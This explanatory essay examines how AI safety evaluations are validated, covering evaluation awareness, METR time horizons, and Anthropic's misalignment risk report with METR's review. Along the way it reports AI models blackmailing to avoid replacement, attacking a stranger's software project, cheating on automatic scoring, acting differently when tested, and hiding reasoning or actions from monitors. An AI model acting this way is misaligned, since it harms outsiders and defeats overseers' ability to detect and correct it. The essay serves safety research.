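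However, asking a model whether it is in a test suggests that possibility to it. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 what their evaluation was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment (whether a model reliably acts as intended). It raised this unprompted in 2% of runs. The 2% could understate how often it recognised the test, since a model may do so without writing it down.

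Anthropic therefore also looks at a model's internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that this awareness seems connected to something the model chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. This is a fair objection, because a developer who knows only how common evaluation awareness is can't correct a misbehaviour rate for it.

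Some experiments do estimate the effect. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and told it to consider first whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was a test. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, and the reasoning that led it to suspect a test might have made it more cautious whatever it concluded.

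In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model not to deceive or secretly break rules. Its rate of such covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in tests unlike the training examples. But the trained model also remarked more often that it was being tested, and the researchers showed that this recognition itself reduced covert actions, so some of the improvement may disappear in real use.

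Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations when it doesn't suspect a test and in 0.5% when it does, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Its measured rate is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.95%, just inside a 1% limit for release. In real use, where it rarely has reason to suspect a test, the rate would be close to 5%. If its successor had the same tendencies but recognised every test, the measured rate would fall to 0.5%, and its developer might announce that misbehaviour had nearly halved even though the rate in real use hadn't changed.

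One remedy is to make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, simulated a coding assistant working inside an AI company and looked for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, and none of the four models they tested could reliably tell transcripts from the simulated setting apart from real deployment. However, two of the models could distinguish evaluation scenarios from deployment when prompted to. A scenario that offers an AI system a perfect opportunity for sabotage may look suspicious however realistic its setting is.

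Even a fully realistic test may not convince a model that it is real. In the July incident, Mythos 5 was on the real internet, dealing with a real person, and still called that person a persona. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models said they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. A model that misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is real can therefore still do harm, so AISI advises evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour because the model said it was in a simulation.

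### Training on the test

A model can also do well on a safety test without recognising that it is a test, if its developer trained it on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared several kinds of training on older Claude models, partly by testing the models on fictional dilemmas in which they could misbehave. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score, but not its results on separate audits of its behaviour.

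Broader training carried over to very different situations. After Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test where the model itself faced the dilemma. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

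Coaching for a language test works in much the same way. Suppose two candidates each raise their speaking score by 10 points, one by drilling past questions with memorised templates and the other by taking conversation classes for a year. Their score reports look the same, but only the second candidate has become better at something the test was supposed to represent. The difference appears when a stranger asks each of them for directions. In the Anthropic study, the separate audits revealed this kind of difference. Without them, a developer could have mistaken the gain from direct training for an improvement in the model's general behaviour.

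If a developer keeps changing its training until its audit results improve, the audits gradually become like past exam questions as well. The developer would therefore need to keep some tests out of both the training data and its decisions about how to train, much as an exam board keeps unused papers locked away.

Training a model to give good advice improved how it acted, yet Mythos 5 could give the right answer and then do the opposite. The two results concern different models and very different tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they had no access to the details of that training. A good test of the advice method would be whether it also reduces misbehaviour after a model has spent hours failing at a hard task.

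### How many scenarios are enough?

A test can miss a dangerous tendency through an unlucky choice of scenarios, even if the model doesn't recognise the test and wasn't trained for it. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

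Imagine that a model had passed all 25 scenarios, with one run of each. If it fails in a proportion *p* of all such situations, and the scenarios are an independent random sample of them, its chance of passing every one is (1 − *p*)²⁵. This chance drops to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 0.11.

At 95% confidence, a system that passes all 25 scenarios in a test could still fail in about one situation in nine. With 100 scenarios and no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate falls to 3%. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, a developer needs 299 scenarios without a failure.

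Rerunning the same scenarios takes less work than writing new ones, but it only shows how consistently the model behaves in those scenarios. Suppose a model always cheats in 4% of situations, perhaps those in which a deadline has already passed, and never cheats otherwise. The chance that none of 25 scenarios includes such a situation is 0.96²⁵, or 36%. Running each scenario ten times gives 250 runs, but the chance of missing the problem is still 36%. With 250 different scenarios, it would be about 0.004%.

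Most cases fall between these extremes, because a model's behaviour varies somewhat from run to run. If testers run each of *m* scenarios *k* times, and two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of *ρ*, the precision of the average is about what they would get from

*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent runs. For 25 scenarios run ten times each, that is 250 if *ρ* is 0, about 45 if it is 0.5, and 25 if it is 1. When *ρ* is 0.5, even endless repetition can't get past 50.

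Opus 5.5, for example, made no attempts in 300 runs, which consisted of 100 scenarios run three times each. This result would rule out a rate above 1% if each repeat were as informative as a new scenario, but only a rate above 3% if the repeats added no information.

The same reasoning applies to Gray Swan's ranking. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4.0%, almost exactly Fable 5.2's figure. GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% could come from cheating 20% of the time in a single scenario, or from a slight tendency to cheat in all of them. The gap between these two models might therefore depend on whether Gray Swan included one particular scenario. A single scenario can't explain the gap between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash, because a model would have to cheat in at least 16 of the 25 scenarios to reach 62.8%.

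As with the 500 office tasks in the earlier example, the scenarios are almost certainly not a random sample of the situations the model will meet. Testers write scenarios they expect to provoke failures, which may push the failure rate above what customers would see, and they leave out whatever they haven't thought of. Before July 2026, AISI had no scenario to test whether a model would attack a stranger's software project. It learned from a test of something else that Mythos 5 would do this.

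## METR's time horizon as a measure of AI capability

AISI's replays measured what models tend to do. Developers and governments also need to know what models are capable of. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, where length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes.

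In November 2026 METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours, which many people will read as "the model can do a day of skilled work". Anyone who defends that reading has to justify METR's choice of tasks, its measurements of how long people take, its automatic scoring, and the generalization from its tasks to ordinary jobs.

### From test results to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, took people a few seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run much faster, took eight hours. For most tasks, METR timed skilled people and used the geometric mean time of their successful attempts as the task's length.

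Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is 50%.

METR's formula is close to the one used in item response theory, but METR fixes a task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time people take to complete it, instead of estimating it from the results. This lets METR express ability in hours, which makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models.

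With natural logarithms and a *β* of 1, the formula simplifies to *p* = *h* / (*h* + *t*). A hypothetical model with a horizon of eight hours would then have the following success probabilities.

| Length of task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 25 minutes | 95% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

This model's horizon at 80% success is two hours, a quarter of its horizon at 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The gap can be smaller, as in the later METR figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites these as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. A manager who wants to hand over work without checking it needs the first two rows of the table, but these show only what the formula implies, because METR had too few tasks to measure horizons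 confidently at success rates like 95%.

### The results in November 2026

METR's 2025 paper estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little more than tripled each year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

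If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would complete an eight-hour task 72% to 77% of the time. So the claim that the model "can do a day of skilled work" would hold about three-quarters of the time on tasks like METR's.

The post's full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is a shortage of long tasks. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that the original tasks mostly took contractors eight hours or less. The best models now complete most of them. On an eight-hour task, the simplified formula gives a model with a 66-hour horizon an 89% chance of success, and a model with twice that horizon a 94% chance. Over 20 such tasks, doubling the horizon would produce only about one more success, which is easy to miss.

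Time horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because human completion times were guessed more often for long tasks than for short ones.

New tasks can narrow the interval, but they are expensive. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

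A given increase in the horizon may also mean something different for longer tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 models' results on 228 METR tasks, estimating each task's difficulty for AI from the models' results as well as from human time. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, which supports METR's method, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

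Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks. If there is, a slightly better model could have a much longer horizon. Nguyen and Fithian suggest plotting difficulty against human time whenever METR adds longer tasks.

### Whose day of work?

A programmer who maintains software can fix it much faster than an equally skilled programmer who is new to the code. Kwa and colleagues tested this on a few problems in METR's own code. One error took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and an outside contractor 81 minutes. Across the problems they could compare, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

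METR's "day of skilled work" is therefore closer to a capable newcomer's first day than to an employee's ordinary day. If the same ratios held for longer tasks, eight hours of a contractor's time would correspond to between 27 minutes and 1.6 hours of a maintainer's. The true difference is probably smaller, because METR designed most of its tasks to need little background knowledge, and a newcomer has to learn the code only once during a long task.

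METR's task lengths also leave out people who failed. When METR calculated its contractors' time horizon the same way as a model's, the result was only about 1.5 hours. METR considers this figure artificially low because its payment scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to another task. But for some long tasks, most people who tried failed, so the times come from the faster or luckier ones. In the later set of 228 tasks, METR had no usable human timing for 29% and relied on an expert's estimate.

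ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how much these problems matter. Accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The trend is more robust than the individual figures because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount doesn't change how fast horizons grow. If all of METR's horizons are four times too long, they are off by two doublings, so at the current pace models will reach any given true horizon only about seven months later than the graph shows. This reasoning fails if the error grows or shrinks with task length. For example, METR may have used more skilled people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler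 couldn't check without more data.

### Code that passes its tests

A program scores every task in METR's original set. Automatic scoring makes testing cheap and consistent, but it limits what the test can include, as with Versant's restricted speaking tasks. In programming, automatic tests are the usual way to check whether new code gives the right results. Code can pass these tests and still be hard to read or break something they don't cover.

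METR has compared such tests with human judgement twice. In the first study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two open-source projects and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of the model's attempts by hand and found that none was ready to use. Even the four that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average, mostly because they lacked adequate tests or documentation of their own. The original programmers had averaged 1.3 hours per task.

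The second, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 and SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

Maintainers are demanding and not always consistent. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions in the sample, although their projects had previously accepted all of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its solutions accepted scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of these were only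 untidy, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

The scoring inference holds here if the score is meant to record only whether the code passed the automatic tests. Most employers would assume that a pass also means the job was finished, which the tests did not reliably show. METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of finishing. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The models are also at least a year old, so the gap may now be quite different.

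### Solutions found by cheating

A model can also satisfy an automatic check without doing the task. In the 2025 study, agents sometimes found the human solution online, and METR excluded those attempts. When METR evaluated GPT-5 that summer, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the review detected many cases of cheating. Gray Swan's later results suggest that the problem affects some models far more than others.

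How evaluators count successful cheating can change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model solves 45% of eight-hour tasks honestly and cheats successfully on another 20%. With a *β* of 1, its horizon is about 15 hours if cheating counts as success and 6.5 hours if it counts as failure.

An employer who wants working software should use the lower figure, which counts cheating as failure. But this figure may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had found no shortcut. Getting round a scoring program also takes skill, which could be useful in a cyberattack. Evaluators should therefore report the horizon with cheating counted as failure and with it counted as success, along with the rate of cheating.

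### From METR's tasks to ordinary work

Kwa and colleagues list several other differences between their tasks and real jobs. No task involves working or competing with others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely ruins the whole task. The environment also changes only when the model changes it, whereas a real programmer's colleagues may rewrite much of the code while the programmer is working on it.

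METR scored its longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. The similar rates are useful evidence for extrapolating the trend, although even the messiest tasks had clear instructions and were scored automatically.

The evidence is weaker outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which human time was a poor guide to whether models could answer questions about videos, and research by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a wide range of paid work. A time horizon means little for work in which human time doesn't predict difficulty for models. The pace of progress may also differ between fields. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, found a speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI points out that computers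 can easily check answers in these fields, so developers can train models by rewarding correct ones.

METR's November update added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

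In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tests extrapolation more directly, Hong (2026) compared six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of general capability.

Epoch's result is compatible with the 27-hour figure, because METR's horizon concerns tasks with checkable answers and requires a model to succeed on only half of them. The result does show why that figure alone doesn't establish that a model could replace a member of staff for a day. However, it comes from one employer, and a model that falls short of an employee's standard can still be useful. For example, a draft report that needs an hour of corrections may save a researcher a day.

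### Two errors with different costs

The decision inference depends on who uses the number. A company that buys an AI system because of an overstated horizon loses money and has to redo the work. Understating capability is more dangerous when a developer or government relies on a model being too weak to cause serious harm. METR relied mainly on this kind of reasoning when it judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low.

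These users should read the same estimate differently. For Opus 4.6, a cautious buyer would start from the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, which gives a 40% chance of success on an eight-hour job under the simplified formula. Someone assessing whether the model could carry out a 32-hour cyberattack should start from the upper end, 66 hours, which gives a 67% chance. The headline figure of 12 hours gives only a 27% chance for the same attack, which would be falsely reassuring if the true horizon were near the top of the interval. These calculations also assume that the work is as easy for the model as METR's tasks of the same length.

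Many buyers need a model that is right almost every time, whereas an attacker may need to succeed only once, so a 50% success rate is the wrong standard for both. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) makes a similar point about scientific breakthroughs, where any chance of success could be transformative. The invented model with an eight-hour horizon had a 20% chance of completing a 32-hour task, so with five independent attempts it would have a 67% chance of succeeding at least once.

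In practice, the extra attempts would probably help less than this. When METR ran a model several times on the same task, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent. A model that fails once is therefore likely to fail again in the same way, unless the attacker changes the instructions or helps it past the difficult part.

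In its 2025 work, METR gave models fairly basic tools and warned that better ones could substantially improve their results. An attacker might well use better tools, and METR's tests may not show how much they would help. A model could also underperform on purpose. METR thought this unlikely for GPT-5, based on its review of the model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the evaluation.

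To show that a model is too weak to cause some kind of harm, evaluators need relevant tasks that it fails even when skilled people have tried hard to help it succeed. As models' time horizons lengthen, such tasks become harder to find and more expensive to make. If a model passes every task in a test, a buyer still learns that it can do that kind of work, but a safety team can't tell where its abilities end.

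## Anthropic's misalignment risk report and METR's review

A developer deciding whether a model is safe to use has to combine evidence about what the model can do with evidence about what it tends to do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an unusually full attempt to make a safety argument from both kinds of evidence. Its 186 pages cover three dangers: misalignment, the automation of AI research, and help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low.

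Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic had the level of risk right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In Kane's terms, Anthropic wrote the interpretive argument and METR supplied part of the validity argument.

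### What Anthropic means by misalignment

The report covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July 2026. The most capable were Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff use heavily to write software and generate training data, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic worries that a model with this much access might, on its own initiative, tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions and make a later catastrophe more likely.

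Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen. A model could do deliberately poor work on safety research, or sabotage particular studies. It could plant weaknesses in code or in the training data of later models. It could copy itself outside the company or run inside it without permission. It could also interfere with other AI developers or with governments.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim and quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment. Under this definition, a computation inside the model that could affect its behavior is misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Claude's constitution. Honest mistakes and sloppy code don't count. The computation doesn't have to be observable. Like bias, misalignment so defined is a construct without a satisfactory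 criterion, so Anthropic has to rely on indirect evidence.

Anthropic then divides misalignment into three kinds. Known misalignment is the kind it already has reason to expect. Unknown pervasive misalignment would affect a broad range of inputs, so training or testing ought to reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. For each kind,

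expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic adds up the three results, then adds the risk from pathways it didn't list and from deliberately engineered misalignment. As thezvi points out, this is true by definition and doesn't help anyone measure the quantities. It is useful because critics can see where each judgement enters the calculation.

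Anthropic doesn't use language testers' terms, but each of its claims depends mainly on one step of a validity argument.

| Anthropic's claim | Step | Warrant it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Scoring | If a model had misbehaved, the people and programs checking its work would have seen signs of it |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Extrapolation | The misbehaviour seen so far won't become much worse when more is at stake |
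| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Explanation | Good test results come from the model's real tendencies, not from recognising tests or training on similar ones |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Generalization | The tests cover enough different conditions to reveal most serious tendencies |
| 5 and 6. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm (only "somewhat likely" for unknown pervasive misalignment) | Extrapolation | The safeguards would also work against a model that was trying to do harm |
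| 7. Threat modelling is sufficient | Domain description | The eight pathways include nearly all of the danger |
| 8. Risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low | Generalization | Nobody has trained the model to misbehave on a signal that ordinary tests don't contain |
| Overall, the risk is low | Decision | A low risk is worth accepting, given the benefits of using the models and the alternatives |

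### Why so much depends on Claim 1

Anthropic uses "covert capabilities" to mean a model's ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that people use to evaluate and restrain it. Its evidence on these capabilities comes from tests in which the models were bad at doing complex reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and picking the right moments to misbehave.

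Several later claims depend on this one because they also reason that a certain kind of misalignment is probably absent since Anthropic hasn't seen it. The strength of that reasoning depends on how likely Anthropic would have been to see the misalignment if it were there. Suppose that before testing there is a 10% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes. If the tests would expose a misaligned model 90% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance to about 1%. If a misaligned model is good at hiding and the tests would expose it only 20% of the time, a clean result reduces the chance only to about 8%.

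If Anthropic is 80% sure that the model is bad at hiding, and misaligned models are no better at hiding than others, the chance of severe misalignment after a clean result is 2.6%. Two-thirds of that chance comes from the possibility that Anthropic is wrong about hiding, and more tests of the same kind would do little to reduce that part. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and the first limitation it lists for its assessment is that the model's covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

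Thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but doubts some of the evidence. A model that is good at hiding might hide that skill on tests of covert ability. Anthropic also disclosed that training had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from graders. If a grader marks down reasoning that mentions a forbidden plan, a model can improve its score by giving up the plan or by leaving it out of the text. Leaving it out exploits the scoring, as a test-taker does by padding an answer when the marker rewards length.

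Thezvi also questions whether Anthropic would notice even open misbehaviour. By his count, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and Anthropic found three intrusions into real systems only when it later reviewed the records, although the models hadn't hidden what they did. The scoring inference therefore also requires someone to check the records, even if there is a good argument that models can't conceal their actions.

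### Known and unknown misalignment

Anthropic had seen its models misbehave when it made Claim 2. It interpreted the behaviour as excessive effort to complete a task, not as pursuit of the model's own goals, and judged that the behaviour wouldn't lead to catastrophe. But when Anthropic published the report, it hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's July incident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project.

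Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) attributed that incident and three others to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic said it had described both problems in earlier system cards and planned to have METR review the incidents independently. It can reasonably say that these problems fit its account of known misalignment, and a failed attempt to get malicious code into one project is far from a catastrophe. But the incidents weaken the extrapolation, because a model willing to attack an outsider to finish an exercise might do something worse with access to a company's training systems.

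Claim 3 has more support. Anthropic says it found no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, which it trained in similar ways. When its researchers deliberately trained models to be broadly misaligned, their misaligned behaviour was obvious. Anthropic also thinks its normal training is unlikely to produce a model that behaves well throughout training and badly afterwards, and that problems had plenty of chances to appear in its alignment assessment.

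Good test results are strong evidence against pervasive misalignment partly because Anthropic calls misalignment pervasive only if it would expect training or testing to reveal it. Claim 4 covers the harder cases, where misalignment appears only in narrow contexts. Anthropic is less confident there and relies more on general experience. Thezvi objects that the narrow context could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or its belief that it has a lot to gain. Either could be common in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

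Claim 7 has a different weakness, which is that Anthropic came up with the eight pathways itself and then explained why each was unlikely to lead to disaster. Thezvi argues that the list would be better evidence if it were a fresh test that Anthropic hadn't prepared for. He also cites recent failures at OpenAI in which models did harm mostly as a side effect of pursuing something else, and corrupted part of the company's training process. A list of deliberate attacks can leave out that kind of harm, which would be construct underrepresentation.

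### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic began these assessments in October 2025 with a practice run for obligations it expected under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for adding safeguards as models become more capable. That first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered only models that Anthropic had already released. Anthropic has since raised its risk rating.

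| Date | Main models assessed | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

In its April assessment, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had taken misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of the model had in rare cases covered up what they did. Anthropic didn't think this raised the risk much. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic said in August that the risk had risen to "low" because of the recent cybersecurity incidents.

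Taken at face value, the August claims would still put the risk from the three kinds of misalignment at "very low". Thezvi explains that Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain of its argument. That is a sensible response to a surprise, even though the formula has no term for the possibility that its inputs are wrong. Thezvi also notes that the overall rating couldn't have been "very low" anyway. Claim 8 puts the risk from engineered misalignment at "low", and a sum of risks can't be smaller than one of its parts.

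The ratings aren't strictly comparable, because the construct changed. In its February report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations among the ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe. By August it had excluded them. Other things being equal, a narrower definition should lower the rating, so the rise from "very low" to "low" may understate how much Anthropic's view changed.

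Anthropic also restructured its argument. In the February 2026 *Risk Report*, the first claim concerned prior expectations, based on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and researchers' difficulty in deliberately producing subtly misaligned models. In August, those reasons became part of Claim 3, and the claim about covert capabilities came first. This is an improvement because it makes the assumption that most needs checking easier for a reviewer to see.

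### How METR could agree with the rating

METR's access to evidence varied over the year. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received redacted and unredacted drafts and other non-public material, and it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March, it used non-public evidence from Anthropic as well as its own measurements of the model's time horizon and some unpublished test results. It found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly but that the report needed more analysis in places.

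The October review was more limited. Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so they could judge whether the argument was complete and plausible but could do little to check the evidence behind it. In Toulmin's terms, they could question a warrant but mostly had to take its backing on trust.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, which they attributed more to limited capabilities than to alignment training or safeguards. But they doubted that Anthropic's argument established this, because they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

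The doubt about detection is serious because Anthropic's rating could be correct even if its methods would have given a more dangerous model the same rating. The rating would then be uninformative, just as a university learns nothing from a fluent candidate's correct pass if the examiner passes everyone.

An invented example shows how two people can agree on a rating while disagreeing about most of the reasons for it. A developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its model is severely misaligned, and a reviewer thinks the chance is 40%. Both think safeguards would stop half of all serious attempts. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe for a weak model and a strong one.

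| Chance that the model could cause a catastrophe if it tried and nobody stopped it | Developer's estimate of the risk | Reviewer's estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 10% |

If "low" means below 1%, the two agree about the weak model, even though their estimates differ by a factor of 20, but disagree about the strong one. METR's agreement with Anthropic therefore may not extend to a more capable model, even one with the same tendencies.

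The capability argument also goes out of date quickly. METR published its review 97 days after the date to which Anthropic's assessment applied. At METR's estimated pace, the longest time horizons would have grown by about 85% in that time. The argument isn't fully independent of Claim 1 either, because a model that is good at hiding could also hide its capabilities.

Thezvi reached a similar position through different reasoning. He rejected Claims 6 and 7 and found several supporting arguments weak, but still thought "low" was the right rating.

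In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about another risk, that of AI automating AI research. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that this risk was low for the July models, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said that AI hadn't yet doubled the pace of its progress, though it admitted being less confident of this than before.

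Anthropic has responded to METR partly by revising its reports. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to publish changes like those in the second. Anthropic also revised the section on automated research. In October, Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led to clearer wording and some improvements in method, but METR kept its conclusions.

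### Safety cases

Engineers call a structured argument of this kind a safety case. Its main claim is that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The writer divides this claim into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result or a calculation. In Britain, the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms must produce a safety case.

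A safety case has the same basic parts as a language-test validity argument, including a claim, evidence, warrants and possible rebuttals. But a safety case concerns a whole system rather than the meaning and use of a score. It may rely on dozens of tests, each of which needs its own validity argument. If Anthropic's alignment assessment doesn't measure what Anthropic thinks it measures, the part of Claim 3 that relies on it fails.

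A safety case can also rest on several arguments, any one of which would be enough, whereas the university applicant's score supports admission only if every step from the recording to the decision holds. For example, a developer can argue that its model won't try to cause harm, and separately that it couldn't cause much harm if it did try. If each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and the two are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. METR could therefore doubt Anthropic's evidence about alignment and still accept the rating.

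The benefit shrinks if both arguments share an assumption. Suppose each still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but there is a 5% chance that both are wrong because a shared assumption is false. The chance that both are wrong then rises from 1% to about 5.3%. In Anthropic's report, the assumption to worry about is that models can't hide what they are doing.

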